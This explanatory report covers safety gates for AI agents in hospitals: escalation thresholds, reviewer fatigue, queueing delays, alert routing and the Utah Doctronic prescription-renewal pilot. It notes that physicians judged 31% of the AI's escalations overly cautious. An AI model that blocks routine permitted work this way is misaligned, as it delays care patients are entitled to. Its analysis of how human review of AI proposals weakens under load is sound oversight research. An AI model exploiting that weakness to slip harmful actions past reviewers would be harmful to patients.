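If clinicians keep dismissing a soft stop, a hospital can redesign it instead of turning it into a block. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts, leaving out hard stops. They looked at four common changes:

- tiering, which makes riskier warnings look or behave differently;
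- shortcuts, such as a button that lowers the dose;
- requiring a reason before the user can dismiss the warning;
- role tailoring, which sends a warning to the person whose job it fits, usually a pharmacist.

Only role tailoring appeared to raise the share of advice that prescribers accepted. In studies where researchers checked charts to see what prescribers eventually did, prescribers accepted 38.7% of advice from pop-ups and 61.6% of advice that reached them in other ways. The second figure comes from only seven studies. In four of them, pharmacists received the warnings, which covered subjects such as antibiotics and doses for patients with kidney problems, so the subject may explain part of the gap. The specific finding about pharmacists came from inspecting a graph.

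There are good reasons to think that sending alerts to pharmacists first helps. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings, deliver the rest more politely than a pop-up, and leave doctors free to think about the patient. The filtering takes pharmacists' time, which a hospital has to count before moving the work to them.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for an override seems to add less than designers hope. The review cites a study in which prescribers often dismissed a warning by saying they would monitor the patient, but the researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases.

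A hospital that tests a redesign should measure acceptance the same way before and after. Studies that checked charts found acceptance rates about twice as high as those in studies that counted only clicks inside the pop-up, because some prescribers dismiss a warning and then fix the order. In one study, acceptance of the same alerts was 47% by chart review and 18% by clicks.

### A procedure for each hazard

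Hospitals have reasons to interrupt clinicians too much. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital, including members of the committees that approve alerts. Committee members said some colleagues feared that clinicians would miss something without a pop-up, or that an inspector would cite the hospital. The clinicians wanted interruptions to match the danger, and would tolerate false alarms for serious hazards. Few of those invited agreed to an interview, so these views may not be typical.

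Asking four questions about each hazard separately makes the choice less dependent on such fears. The questions are based on the findings above, but they are a starting point and have not been tested as a protocol.

1. How severe is the harm, and can staff reverse it? A severe or permanent harm justifies interrupting people. A minor one that staff can easily correct usually does not.
2. How often is the gate right? The hospital can estimate this in shadow mode, and the next section deals with the numbers. A gate that is often wrong should not block a clinician. In the radiology simulation, only about a third of blocks were justified, which is tolerable for an AI agent that can try again in seconds but not for a doctor who must phone someone each time.
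3. How much could a delay hurt? The hospital should consider the patient who most needs the blocked action, at the hour when the fewest staff are available to release it. If that patient could come to harm, a hard stop needs a fast emergency bypass, or the hospital should use a soft stop.
4. Is a safe alternative at hand? A block costs little if the screen offers the right dose or an earlier test result. Without an alternative, it may leave the patient untreated.

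A hard stop is reasonable when the gate is nearly always right, a delay is safe and an alternative exists. If any of these conditions is not met, a soft stop is appropriate for serious harm and a silent notice for minor harm.

Methotrexate tablets are a clear case for a hard stop. Patients with arthritis take the drug once a week, and daily use can kill them. PSQH's *Call to Action* describes a man who received it through a mix-up with another medicine, took it daily as the label directed and died less than a month later. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organization, tells hospitals to require a hard stop that verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis for every daily order (ISMP (2024)). Outside cancer care, a daily order is very likely a mistake, the prescriber can order the weekly dose instead, and a short wait for a pharmacist should rarely matter.

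The sample hazards below show how the answers can differ. A hospital's own staffing and error rates may change some of them.

| Hazard | Suggested strength | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daily methotrexate tablets without a cancer diagnosis | Hard stop that a pharmacist can release | The error can kill, and a weekly dose is available |
| An AI agent's order for the wrong patient | Hard stop | Fixed rules detect it reliably, and the harm may be permanent |
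| Same-day repeat of a laboratory test | Hard stop if the laboratory can release it by phone; otherwise a soft stop | The earlier result is usually enough |
| Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Soft stop and a pharmacist's call | Bleeding is dangerous, but some patients urgently need both drugs |
| High predicted suicide risk at a clinic visit | Soft stop | The harm is grave, and clinicians rarely act on a silent notice |
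| Minor drug interaction that needs only routine monitoring | Silent notice | The harm is small and staff can correct it later |

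## Setting the threshold when reviewers' attention is limited

A gate that scores risk needs a threshold, the risk score at which it interrupts a reviewer. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful actions, but it also gives reviewers more cases, and they may check each one less carefully. Past some point, lowering it further can let more harm through. That point depends on how quickly reviewers' accuracy falls as their caseload grows, and there is little direct evidence on this for AI gates.

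### The escalation rule for one case

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and the gate can either let it go ahead or escalate it to a reviewer. The choice depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is harmful
- H, the harm if a harmful action goes ahead
- s, the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action
- c, the cost of the review, including any harm from the patient's wait
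- f, the chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects a good action
- D, the cost of that wrong rejection

H, c and D must be in the same unit. Without a review, the expected harm is p × H. With one, it falls to p × (1 − s) × H, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. The review therefore saves p × s × H. Against that, the hospital pays c every time and risks a wrong rejection whenever the action was good. Escalation pays when

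p × s × H > c + (1 − p) × f × D

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (c + f × D) / (s × H + f × D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each review counts as a loss of 1 unit, each harmful action that goes through as 200, and each wrong rejection as 10. Suppose also that reviewers reject 5% of good actions. If they catch 90% of harmful ones, the gate should escalate any action with more than a 0.8% chance of being harmful. The threshold rises to 1.2% if they catch 60%, and to 2.5% if they catch 30%. The gate should escalate fewer actions when reviewers are less reliable, because each review prevents less harm.

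The threshold also depends on the hazard. If the harm were ten times greater, a threshold of about 0.08% would be justified with reviewers who catch 90%. Khan and Schnipper's clinicians would tolerate false alarms for some serious hazards, including sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But they also named sepsis alerts as an example of useless alerts, and one said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." A grave harm justifies a low threshold, but the resulting false alarms can make clinicians less likely to act on a real case.

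### An invented example with 1,000 proposals a day

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals a day, and 20 of them are harmful. The hospital can run its gate at one of two settings. Sensitivity is the share of harmful proposals the gate flags, and specificity is the share of good ones it leaves alone. All the numbers are invented, including the reviewers' catch rates.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
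| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Harmful proposals flagged | 18 | 15 |
| Good proposals flagged | 98 | about 20 |
| Total flags | 116 | about 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 43% |
| Share of flagged harmful proposals that reviewers catch | 60% | 95% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 10.8 | 14.3 |

Setting A flags more harmful proposals than setting B but stops fewer. Under A, about nine harmful actions a day still go ahead, and reviewers approved seven of those. Under B, about six go ahead, nearly all because the gate never flagged them.

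B stops about 14.3 harmful proposals, so A stops more only if its reviewers catch more than about 79% of the 18 they see. In general, A's catch rate must be more than five sixths of B's, because B flags 15 harmful proposals for every 18 that A flags. That fraction stays the same however many of the 1,000 proposals are harmful.

If A's reviewers caught 85%, A would stop 15.3 harmful actions, one more than B. But at five minutes per case, its 81 extra reviews would take nearly seven hours a day.

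The hospital would not have seen this problem by applying the escalation rule for one case. If A flags everything that B flags plus 81 more cases, those extra flags include three harmful proposals, or 3.7%, which is well above the 1.2% threshold calculated earlier for reviewers who catch 60%. On average, the extra flags therefore look worth escalating when each is considered alone, but escalating all of them makes patients less safe.

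The rule goes wrong because it treats s as fixed. In this example, 81 extra flags lower the catch rate by 35 percentage points, or about 0.43 points per flag. With 15 harmful proposals already in B's queue, one more flag therefore leads reviewers to miss about 0.065 more of them. An average extra flag adds only about 0.035 to the number caught. The full rule needs another cost on its right-hand side:

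(fall in s from one more case) × (harmful actions already in the queue) × H

This cost is small when the queue is short or the reviewers have time to spare. It grows as they approach their limit.

### Does attention fall with load?

The best-known test of the assumption involves ordinary reminders, not AI. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Their software had produced about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same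 patient that year.

Part of the 30% drop in acceptance probably occurs because each extra reminder adds to the total that acceptance is measured against. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If that clinician received one more and still acted on the same number, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%. The finding is therefore consistent with clinicians having time for a roughly fixed number of reminders, however many appear.

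Reviewers with time for 60 careful checks a day could handle every flag under Setting B but only about half of those under Setting A. Unless they could tell which flags mattered most, they would miss about half of the harmful proposals.

Acceptance also doesn't measure whether clinicians responded correctly. An earlier chart review, which Ancker and colleagues cite, comes closer to what designers of a gate need to know. Experts judged which overrides of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate, and the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

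But Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so total workload did not seem to matter. Acceptance generally did not decline after a reminder was introduced. However, they could follow only six new reminders, and they cite a trial of a different kind of alert, for recruiting patients into research, in which responses fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

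About a quarter of the reminders were repeats. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. A gate can therefore save attention with little loss by not raising the same issue again unless the patient's record has changed. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* proposes a simpler limit of showing an alert at most two or three times per visit.

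Hours worked may matter more than the number of patients. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, an AI adviser for emergency doctors. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four-week study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift, so a 50% chance would drop to about 21% after four more hours.

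Yesil blames fatigue, but doctors may also have fewer new decisions to make late in a shift. They were more likely to use SHAKED for radiology consultations, so they may have been saving it for cases where it helped most. The tool was also optional, whereas a reviewer who has to sign a draft cannot leave it unopened. That reviewer can still sign without reading, which the study did not test for.

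A second trial did examine which AI errors doctors catch. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a *medRxiv* preprint, describes a language model that drafted discharge summaries in a pediatric emergency department. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. None of the discrepancies left in the final records was serious.

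Yesil reports no measure of the doctors' workload, so the trial can't show that busy reviewers miss more. It does show that one value of s can't cover every kind of error, since doctors caught 82% of the unsupported statements and 27% of the wrong abbreviations in the same set of drafts. A shorter queue may not help much with errors that look right at a glance, so a hospital would probably do better to check abbreviations against an approved list than to escalate more drafts.

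Reviewers' false-alarm rate can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The share of normal scans wrongly called abnormal therefore rose from 17% to 28%. If the same happened to people reviewing an AI's proposals, f would rise during a session, and each escalation would put more good actions at risk. But time of day is only a rough stand-in for workload.

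Studies of patient monitor alarms give some indirect support. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerting. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including ones that could signal that a patient was deteriorating.

Reviewers probably catch less as their queue grows, but none of these studies measured how much less. The fall from 95% to 60% in the example is a guess.

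### Planning around a tired reviewer

If reviewers do tire, software could ration their attention instead of applying the same threshold all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this, FALCON. It is a form of learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to answer itself and which to pass to a person.

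FALCON works through a session of 100 or 200 images, one at a time. It either classifies each image itself or passes it to a person, depending on the image and on how many it has already passed on. During training, it earns a point for every correct answer, whether its own or the person's. Since each image it passes on can make the person less accurate later, FALCON learns to reserve the person for the images where their help improves accuracy most.

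The developers also set a minimum and maximum share of cases to send to the person. During training, the penalty for going outside those limits grows until the software stays within them. For example, limits of 55% and 65% leave the AI with about 40% of the cases.

The person's accuracy follows a fixed curve. It rises during a short warm-up and then falls towards a floor. After n cases, the falling part is

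accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

Here m is the number of cases after which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k sets how steeply it falls. With a peak of 95%, a floor of 65%, m = 40 and k = 0.1, the reviewer is correct about 91% of the time after 20 cases, 80% after 40 and 69% after 60. These values are within the ranges that Zhang and colleagues used for slides of colon tissue.

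The images and the AI's answers in these tests were real, but the reviewer was simulated. For each case that FALCON passed to the reviewer, a program randomly drew a right or wrong answer, with the odds set by the curve. The shape of the curve comes from general research in psychology. The simulation treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session.

In a 1997 study of mammograms, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. In one test, Zhang and colleagues applied that decline to the colon slides, and FALCON still did better than the other methods. The answers were simulated, so the test does not show how FALCON would work with a real radiologist.

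FALCON's advantage was largest when the simulated person tired quickly. On everyday photographs, with every method trained for the test's fatigue pattern, it beat the next best method by 5.0 points on a score that averages accuracy over different divisions of the work. The lead was only 0.8 points when the person stayed accurate throughout, and 0.9 points in the main test on colon slides. A hospital would therefore need to know how fast its own reviewers tire to judge whether the method was worth installing.

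A safety gate also differs from these tests because its reviewer sees the AI's proposal first and may simply accept it, while FALCON's simulated person classifies each image independently. When the person is tired, FALCON leaves more decisions to the AI. At a gate, this would mean letting more proposals through unreviewed late in a shift. That might be acceptable for low-risk paperwork, but a high-risk order still needs a signature, so the hospital would have to find a fresh reviewer.

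The system that Mou and colleagues propose doesn't assume a particular curve. It uses a record of whether the person's recent answers were right, so it could respond if a radiologist recovered after lunch. But a hospital may not find out for days whether a reviewer was right, and sometimes never does. The experts in these experiments were also simulated, although some followed accuracy curves from real people who had labeled photographs.

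### What an interruption costs

The escalation rule also needs a value for c, the burden of a review. Khan and Schnipper cite a study of a large academic health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month for hospital inpatients. Clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on them in total, or just under five seconds per alert. This figure leaves out most of the burden.

An average of five seconds mostly reflects how fast people dismiss alerts, not how long a proper check takes. At five seconds each, reviewers would finish Setting A's 116 flags in under ten minutes but check almost nothing. At five minutes each, they would need nearly ten hours. If the time per alert falls after launch, a hospital should not assume reviewers have become more efficient, because they may have stopped reading the alerts.

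The measured time also excludes the time a clinician needs to return to the interrupted task after the alert closes. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". If returning to the task took another 30 seconds per alert, an assumed figure, the 71 hours a month would become about 510.

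Some of the work a safety gate creates happens away from the screen. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* discusses a hard stop that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat a test. The estimated saving of $183,586 over two years included materials and laboratory staff but not the doctors' time on the phone.

Besides taking up time, false alarms make clinicians trust alerts less. The clinicians in Khan and Schnipper's study had lost trust in alerts and overrode most of them, useful or not. The escalation rule represents this loss of trust as a lower s for every later case.

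Building an alert also costs money. Khan and Schnipper cite a project that spent between $252 and $518 on each of 94 drug alerts, with yearly maintenance adding 10% to 20%. A hospital should count this cost when it decides whether to create an alert, but the cost doesn't affect whether one more case is worth escalating.

### Estimating the numbers before launch

A hospital can estimate much of what it needs to set a threshold by running the gate silently, in shadow mode. New alerts at the hospital that Khan and Schnipper studied often run this way for a few weeks, and sometimes for a month. Staff can use a log of the gate's scores to count how many flags each possible threshold would have produced per day. Clinicians can then check a sample of the flags to see how many were right.

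They also need to check proposals the gate would have passed, since otherwise nobody will know what it missed. In the invented example, a random sample of 200 passed proposals would contain about one harmful action under Setting B and often none under Setting A, so the hospital would need to take a much larger sample or concentrate on the riskiest kinds of action.

A model's confidence score can be used as p only if it matches how often the proposals are harmful. If the model gives a group of proposals a 5% chance of being harmful, clinicians who check them should find that about 5% are. If they find 1% or 20%, the hospital has to correct the scores before using them in the rule.

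Shadow mode cannot measure s, because no reviewer sees the flags. A short pilot could estimate it by having reviewers check draft proposals that cannot reach a patient, with known errors mixed in. Some reviewers would get about 35 cases a day and others 116, in the same hours and alongside their normal work. The hospital could then compare their catch rates with the five-sixths requirement. It should record each type of error separately, since an average could hide a problem like the one with abbreviations.

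Until it has those results, a hospital can start from the number of cases its reviewers can check carefully in a day. It can rank proposals by p × H and escalate the highest-ranked ones up to that number, while still requiring a signature for actions too dangerous to release without one. If those actions alone exceed the reviewers' capacity, changing the threshold will not help, and the hospital needs more reviewers or fewer proposals from the AI. The hospital should also repeat the calculation after launch, because the AI's error rate and the reviewers' habits may change.

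## Escalation: who receives the case and how fast

When a gate escalates a case, a patient or colleague waits until somebody decides it. A hospital should settle in advance who receives each kind of case, how long that person has to respond, and what happens if nobody does. Research offers little guidance on who should receive a case. The review *Clinical outcomes of digital sensor alerting systems in remote monitoring* lists two open questions: which team members an alert should reach and by what channel.

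### The path of one case

In the earlier example, an AI agent drafts a lower dose of a drug after reading a patient's kidney results. The gate holds the draft at 4 pm because two readings conflict, and the patient's next dose is due at 6 pm. The escalation path below is a suggestion, and its times are invented.

1. The case goes to the ward pharmacist on duty. The hospital assigns the job to a role and makes sure that someone fills that role at every hour of the week. A named individual goes home, and people who share an inbox may each assume that a colleague will answer.
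2. The message gives the patient's name and ward, the current and proposed doses, both kidney readings with their times, the reason for the hold, and the time of the next dose. It ends with the decision that the pharmacist has to make.
3. The pharmacist has until 5 pm. The deadline depends on when the patient could come to harm, so it leaves an hour to change the order and tell the nurse.
4. If the pharmacist has not accepted the case by 4:30, the software pages a second pharmacist. At 5 pm it pages the doctor covering the ward.
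5. If nobody has decided by 5:30, a default applies that the hospital chose in advance. For this drug, the nurse delays the 6 pm dose and phones the senior doctor on call.
6. The decision goes to the nurse who gives the drug. The software also closes the agent's draft, so that the agent does not raise the same case again an hour later.

If nobody accepts the case, it goes to a second pharmacist well before the deadline for deciding it. Otherwise the second pharmacist would hear of it with no time left. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* similarly argues for redundancy. Hospitals with emergency teams still fail to rescue some patients, mostly because the system depends on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. Industries that need very high reliability add a second route so that one failure does not disable the whole system.

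The default is easy to forget because doing nothing looks neutral. If everyone ignores the message in this example, the patient gets the old dose at 6 pm, which may be too high for failing kidneys. Delaying the dose by default is reasonable for a drug that a patient can safely go without for a few hours, but not for one that prevents seizures. The hospital therefore has to choose a default for each type of drug.

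### How long a case waits

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first estimate of the delay. It needs three quantities:

- λ (lambda), the average number of cases that arrive per minute
- s, the average number of minutes a reviewer spends on a case
- ρ (rho), the share of the time that each reviewer is busy

With one reviewer, ρ = λ × s, and the average wait before the review starts is

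W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With two reviewers who share one queue, ρ = λ × s / 2, and the average wait is

W = s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

In the example with 1,000 proposals a day, the stricter setting produced about 12 escalations an hour over a ten-hour day, and the looser one about 3.5. Suppose each takes 4 minutes to review. At 12 an hour (λ = 0.2 per minute), one reviewer is busy 80% of the time (ρ = 0.8), and the average wait is 4 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 16 minutes. With two reviewers, each is busy 40% of the time (ρ = 0.4), and the average wait falls to 4 × 0.16 / 0.84 minutes, or about 46 seconds.

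| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Average wait | Cases that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 80% | 16 minutes | 49% |
| 12 | 2 | 40% | 0.8 minutes | 1% |
| 3.5 | 1 | 23% | 1.2 minutes | 3% |

Sending fewer cases to one reviewer therefore shortens the wait almost as much as hiring a second one.

The wait rises steeply as a reviewer's spare time runs out. Cases wait an average of 36 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and 76 minutes at 95%. If each review took 5 minutes instead of 4, one reviewer with 12 cases an hour would have no spare time, and the queue would keep growing. A hospital that asks reviewers to check more carefully may also need to hire another reviewer.

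These formulas assume that cases arrive at random, that reviewers take them in order, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the 16-minute wait would fall to 8 minutes. The formulas also assume that the reviewer has no other work and that cases arrive at the same rate all day, which is rarely true in a hospital.

Suppose that 20 cases an hour arrive during two busy hours and 10 an hour during the other eight, an average of 12 an hour over the day. One reviewer can finish only 15 an hour, so ten cases have piled up by the end of the busy period, and the next one waits about 40 minutes. The reviewer then needs another two hours to clear the backlog.

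Nights cause a different problem. There may be only one case an hour, but the person covering the queue may also be looking after a ward. If that person checks the queue once an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes, however few cases there are. If 100 daytime cases wait one minute each and ten night cases wait 30, the average for the whole day is under 4 minutes, which is not typical of either shift. Some of the programs in the remote-monitoring review collected data only during office hours, so their results don't cover nights.

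A hospital should plan for its busiest hour and its least-staffed shift, and track the share of cases that miss their deadline at each hour of the day. Reviewers can also take the most urgent cases first, though the others then wait longer. The override protocol should include a way to bypass the queue for patients who cannot wait at all.

### Nurses who screen the alerts

The best evidence about who should receive a case comes from hospital software that predicts which patients are about to get much worse. This software warns staff without blocking anything, so it is not strictly a safety gate, but a hospital still has to choose who gets the warning first.

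Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California use a model called Advance Alert Monitor, which recalculates patients' risk every hour. Its alerts go to nurses at a remote site, who read the patient's record and decide whether to phone the hospital. If they do, a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who deteriorate on ordinary wards, examines the patient and talks to the doctor. Ward staff never see the alerts that the remote nurses screen out.

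*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) followed the rollout at 19 hospitals. It compared patients who reached the alert threshold with similar patients at hospitals where the program had not yet started. After statistical adjustment, patients in the program were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. The hospitals introduced the alerts, the remote nurses and a standard response together, so the study can't isolate the benefit of the screening.

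A remote team can also shorten waits by combining the queues of several hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each have one reviewer and 12 cases an hour, with an average wait of 16 minutes. If they combine their queues, each reviewer is as busy as before, but the queueing formulas give an average wait of about 7 minutes, because a reviewer who would have been idle at one hospital can now take a case from the other.

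Duke University Hospital put nurses in a similar position with Sepsis Watch, a model for detecting sepsis in emergency department patients. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how rapid response nurses watched a list of high-risk patients and phoned the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat them. The paper is an account of building and introducing the system, so it does not establish whether patients did better.

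Relaying a warning by phone takes tact as well as time. The nurse has to interrupt a doctor who may already have considered sepsis, then pass on a prediction the nurse can't fully explain. A hospital that plans only for screening time will underestimate this work.

In May 2025, Duke launched a separate system for adults who are deteriorating on its intermediate care units. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, the system sends 8.7 notifications a day to the charge nurse of the Patient Response Team. Even at 15 minutes each, these would take only about two hours of nursing time a day. By mid-April, the system had sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay, so the nurse often receives repeat notifications about the same patient.

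### Calling the team automatically

RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, removed the screening step. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into a widely used health record system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a committee first checked how often the alerts fired and for which patients, found the alerts too sensitive, and adjusted them. It sorted scores into green (0 to 30), yellow (31 to 59) and red (60 or higher). The committee chose to send alerts to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own doctor or bedside nurse.

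Nahass and colleagues (2026) evaluated the software in *NEJM AI*. It recalculates scores every 15 minutes and notifies the rapid response team when a patient enters the highest band, according to Choose New Jersey's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patient Deterioration*. Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. The teams also went out more often, Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

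The raw figures overstate the benefit somewhat. They correspond to a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the fall was 18% after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Other changes between the two periods could explain part of that 18%. The program also included more than automatic calls. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* also credits staff education, greater awareness and alerts in the record.

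At these death rates, 18% lower odds means roughly a 14% lower risk of dying, which is close to Kaiser's 16%. We can't tell from this comparison whether screening makes a difference, because Kaiser counted deaths within 30 days, RWJBarnabas counted deaths in hospital, and the two used different models on different patients. Nobody has randomly assigned some hospitals to send alerts to a screening nurse and others to send the same alerts straight to the team.

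A third design sends the alert to the people already caring for the patient. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers four general medical units at one academic hospital, where an alert from the same Epic index prompted nurses and physicians to follow a joint procedure. The study included 9,938 patients and compared those just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be about equally ill. The risk of a bad outcome was 10.4 percentage points lower with the intervention.

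That outcome combined cardiac or respiratory arrest, transfer to intensive care and any call to the rapid response team. The study therefore counted a team call as a failure. The RWJBarnabas alert was meant to prompt that call, so its program could look harmful by this measure even if it saved lives.

Until someone tests the designs against each other, the choice between having a nurse screen alerts and calling the response team automatically depends mainly on how often the ward's alerts are false and how quickly its patients deteriorate. Screening spares the ward and the team wasted trips when most alerts are false. When alerts are usually right and patients deteriorate within minutes, screening may delay help too long. Automatic calls also require enough staff to answer them, including at night.

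### When an AI interviews the patient and a doctor decides later

Google's guardrailed AMIE, an AI that interviews patients but must not give them individual advice, sends every case to a physician, who reviews it after the chat. The system can therefore save physicians time only by making each review shorter.

The AI drafts a message to the patient and a note covering what the patient reported, any measurable findings, an assessment, and a plan. Google developed the reviewing screen with ten outpatient physicians, who wanted the original conversation beside the note so they could compare the two. The physician can edit the note and then either approve a message to the patient or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no part of the plan before that decision.

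*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reports a test with actors in 60 invented cases. An AI interviewed the patients but was not allowed to give advice, and nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced doctors did the same interviews under the same rule. The AI took better histories than the clinicians, and its cases led to better final decisions after a supervising physician reviewed them. Reviewing a case also took less time than a full consultation had in earlier research. But the paper acknowledges that the comparison probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because few are used to interviewing patients without advising them.

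The trial did not test what happens when cases pile up. The physician can review a case whenever it is convenient after the interview. That delay is fine for a patient with a mild rash but dangerous for one who needs hospital care that day, unless the message makes the urgency obvious. In one example from the trial printed in the paper, the AI's note did not specifically mention that the patient might need hospital admission. If a clinic sorted its queue by such notes, that patient could wait behind routine cases. A fixed rule that scans the conversation for danger signs would be a sensible second check.

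### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, the AI service that renews prescriptions in Utah, has the most public record of an AI escalating real patients' cases. It confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. The final terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title.

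A case can reach a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah in three ways:

- The AI must escalate if the pharmacy record shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It must also do so if the information conflicts, the case is complex or outside guidelines, or the drug may be causing complications.
- The patient can ask for a physician at any point.
- The pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can send it to a physician before dispensing the drug.

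This power lets the pharmacist act as a backup even when the AI doesn't detect its own mistake. Escalation is weaker for technical failures. If the AI cannot confirm the patient's identity or read the label, it tells the patient and gives an email address for technical support, which may not help a patient who is about to run out of blood pressure tablets get more.

The agreement also sets no deadline for the physician's answer. The company has to measure the time from a request to its arrival at the pharmacy, but only from the third phase, when most renewals no longer need a physician beforehand. Delays are most likely in the first phase, when a physician has to approve every renewal.

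In Utah, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of most drugs without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memo cites this rule as a precedent for renewing drugs with limited information. The rule would also be a good default for patients in Doctronic's queue when nobody answers in time, provided that the service told them about it.

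### How many cases Utah's physicians received

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

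Out of every 100 cases, the AI escalated 28, about nine of which did not need a physician. It recommended renewal for the other 72, but in six or seven of those the physician wanted more information first. Without the review, those patients would have received their drugs despite that missing information.

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and in most cases disagreed with the first physician's request for more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged the cases from information that the AI had gathered. The state has since started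 an independent review.

The percentages probably leave out many people who asked for a renewal, because the AI completed only about a quarter of the requests it received. Including those it didn't complete, it received fewer than nine requests a day through September, so how long patients would wait if thousands used the program is still untested.

Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, has said that the system often sends doctors uncontroversial decisions (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The office considers this caution appropriate for a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic says it can adjust the AI to approve more. If it could remove only the nine unnecessary escalations in every 100 cases, physicians would have a third fewer escalations to review, at no risk. In practice, a less cautious setting would probably also let through some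 of the 19 cases that did need a physician.

### Problems and changes

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the program only after the agreement was in place. The letter, signed by 11 of the board's 14 members, asked the state to suspend the program. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) on the ground that a physician still reviewed every renewal, a reason that applies only during the first phase.

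The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says that after about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Reported disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks they are unlikely to harm ordinary users. These results cover only a few months in which a physician checked each renewal, so they can't establish how safe the system would be without that check.

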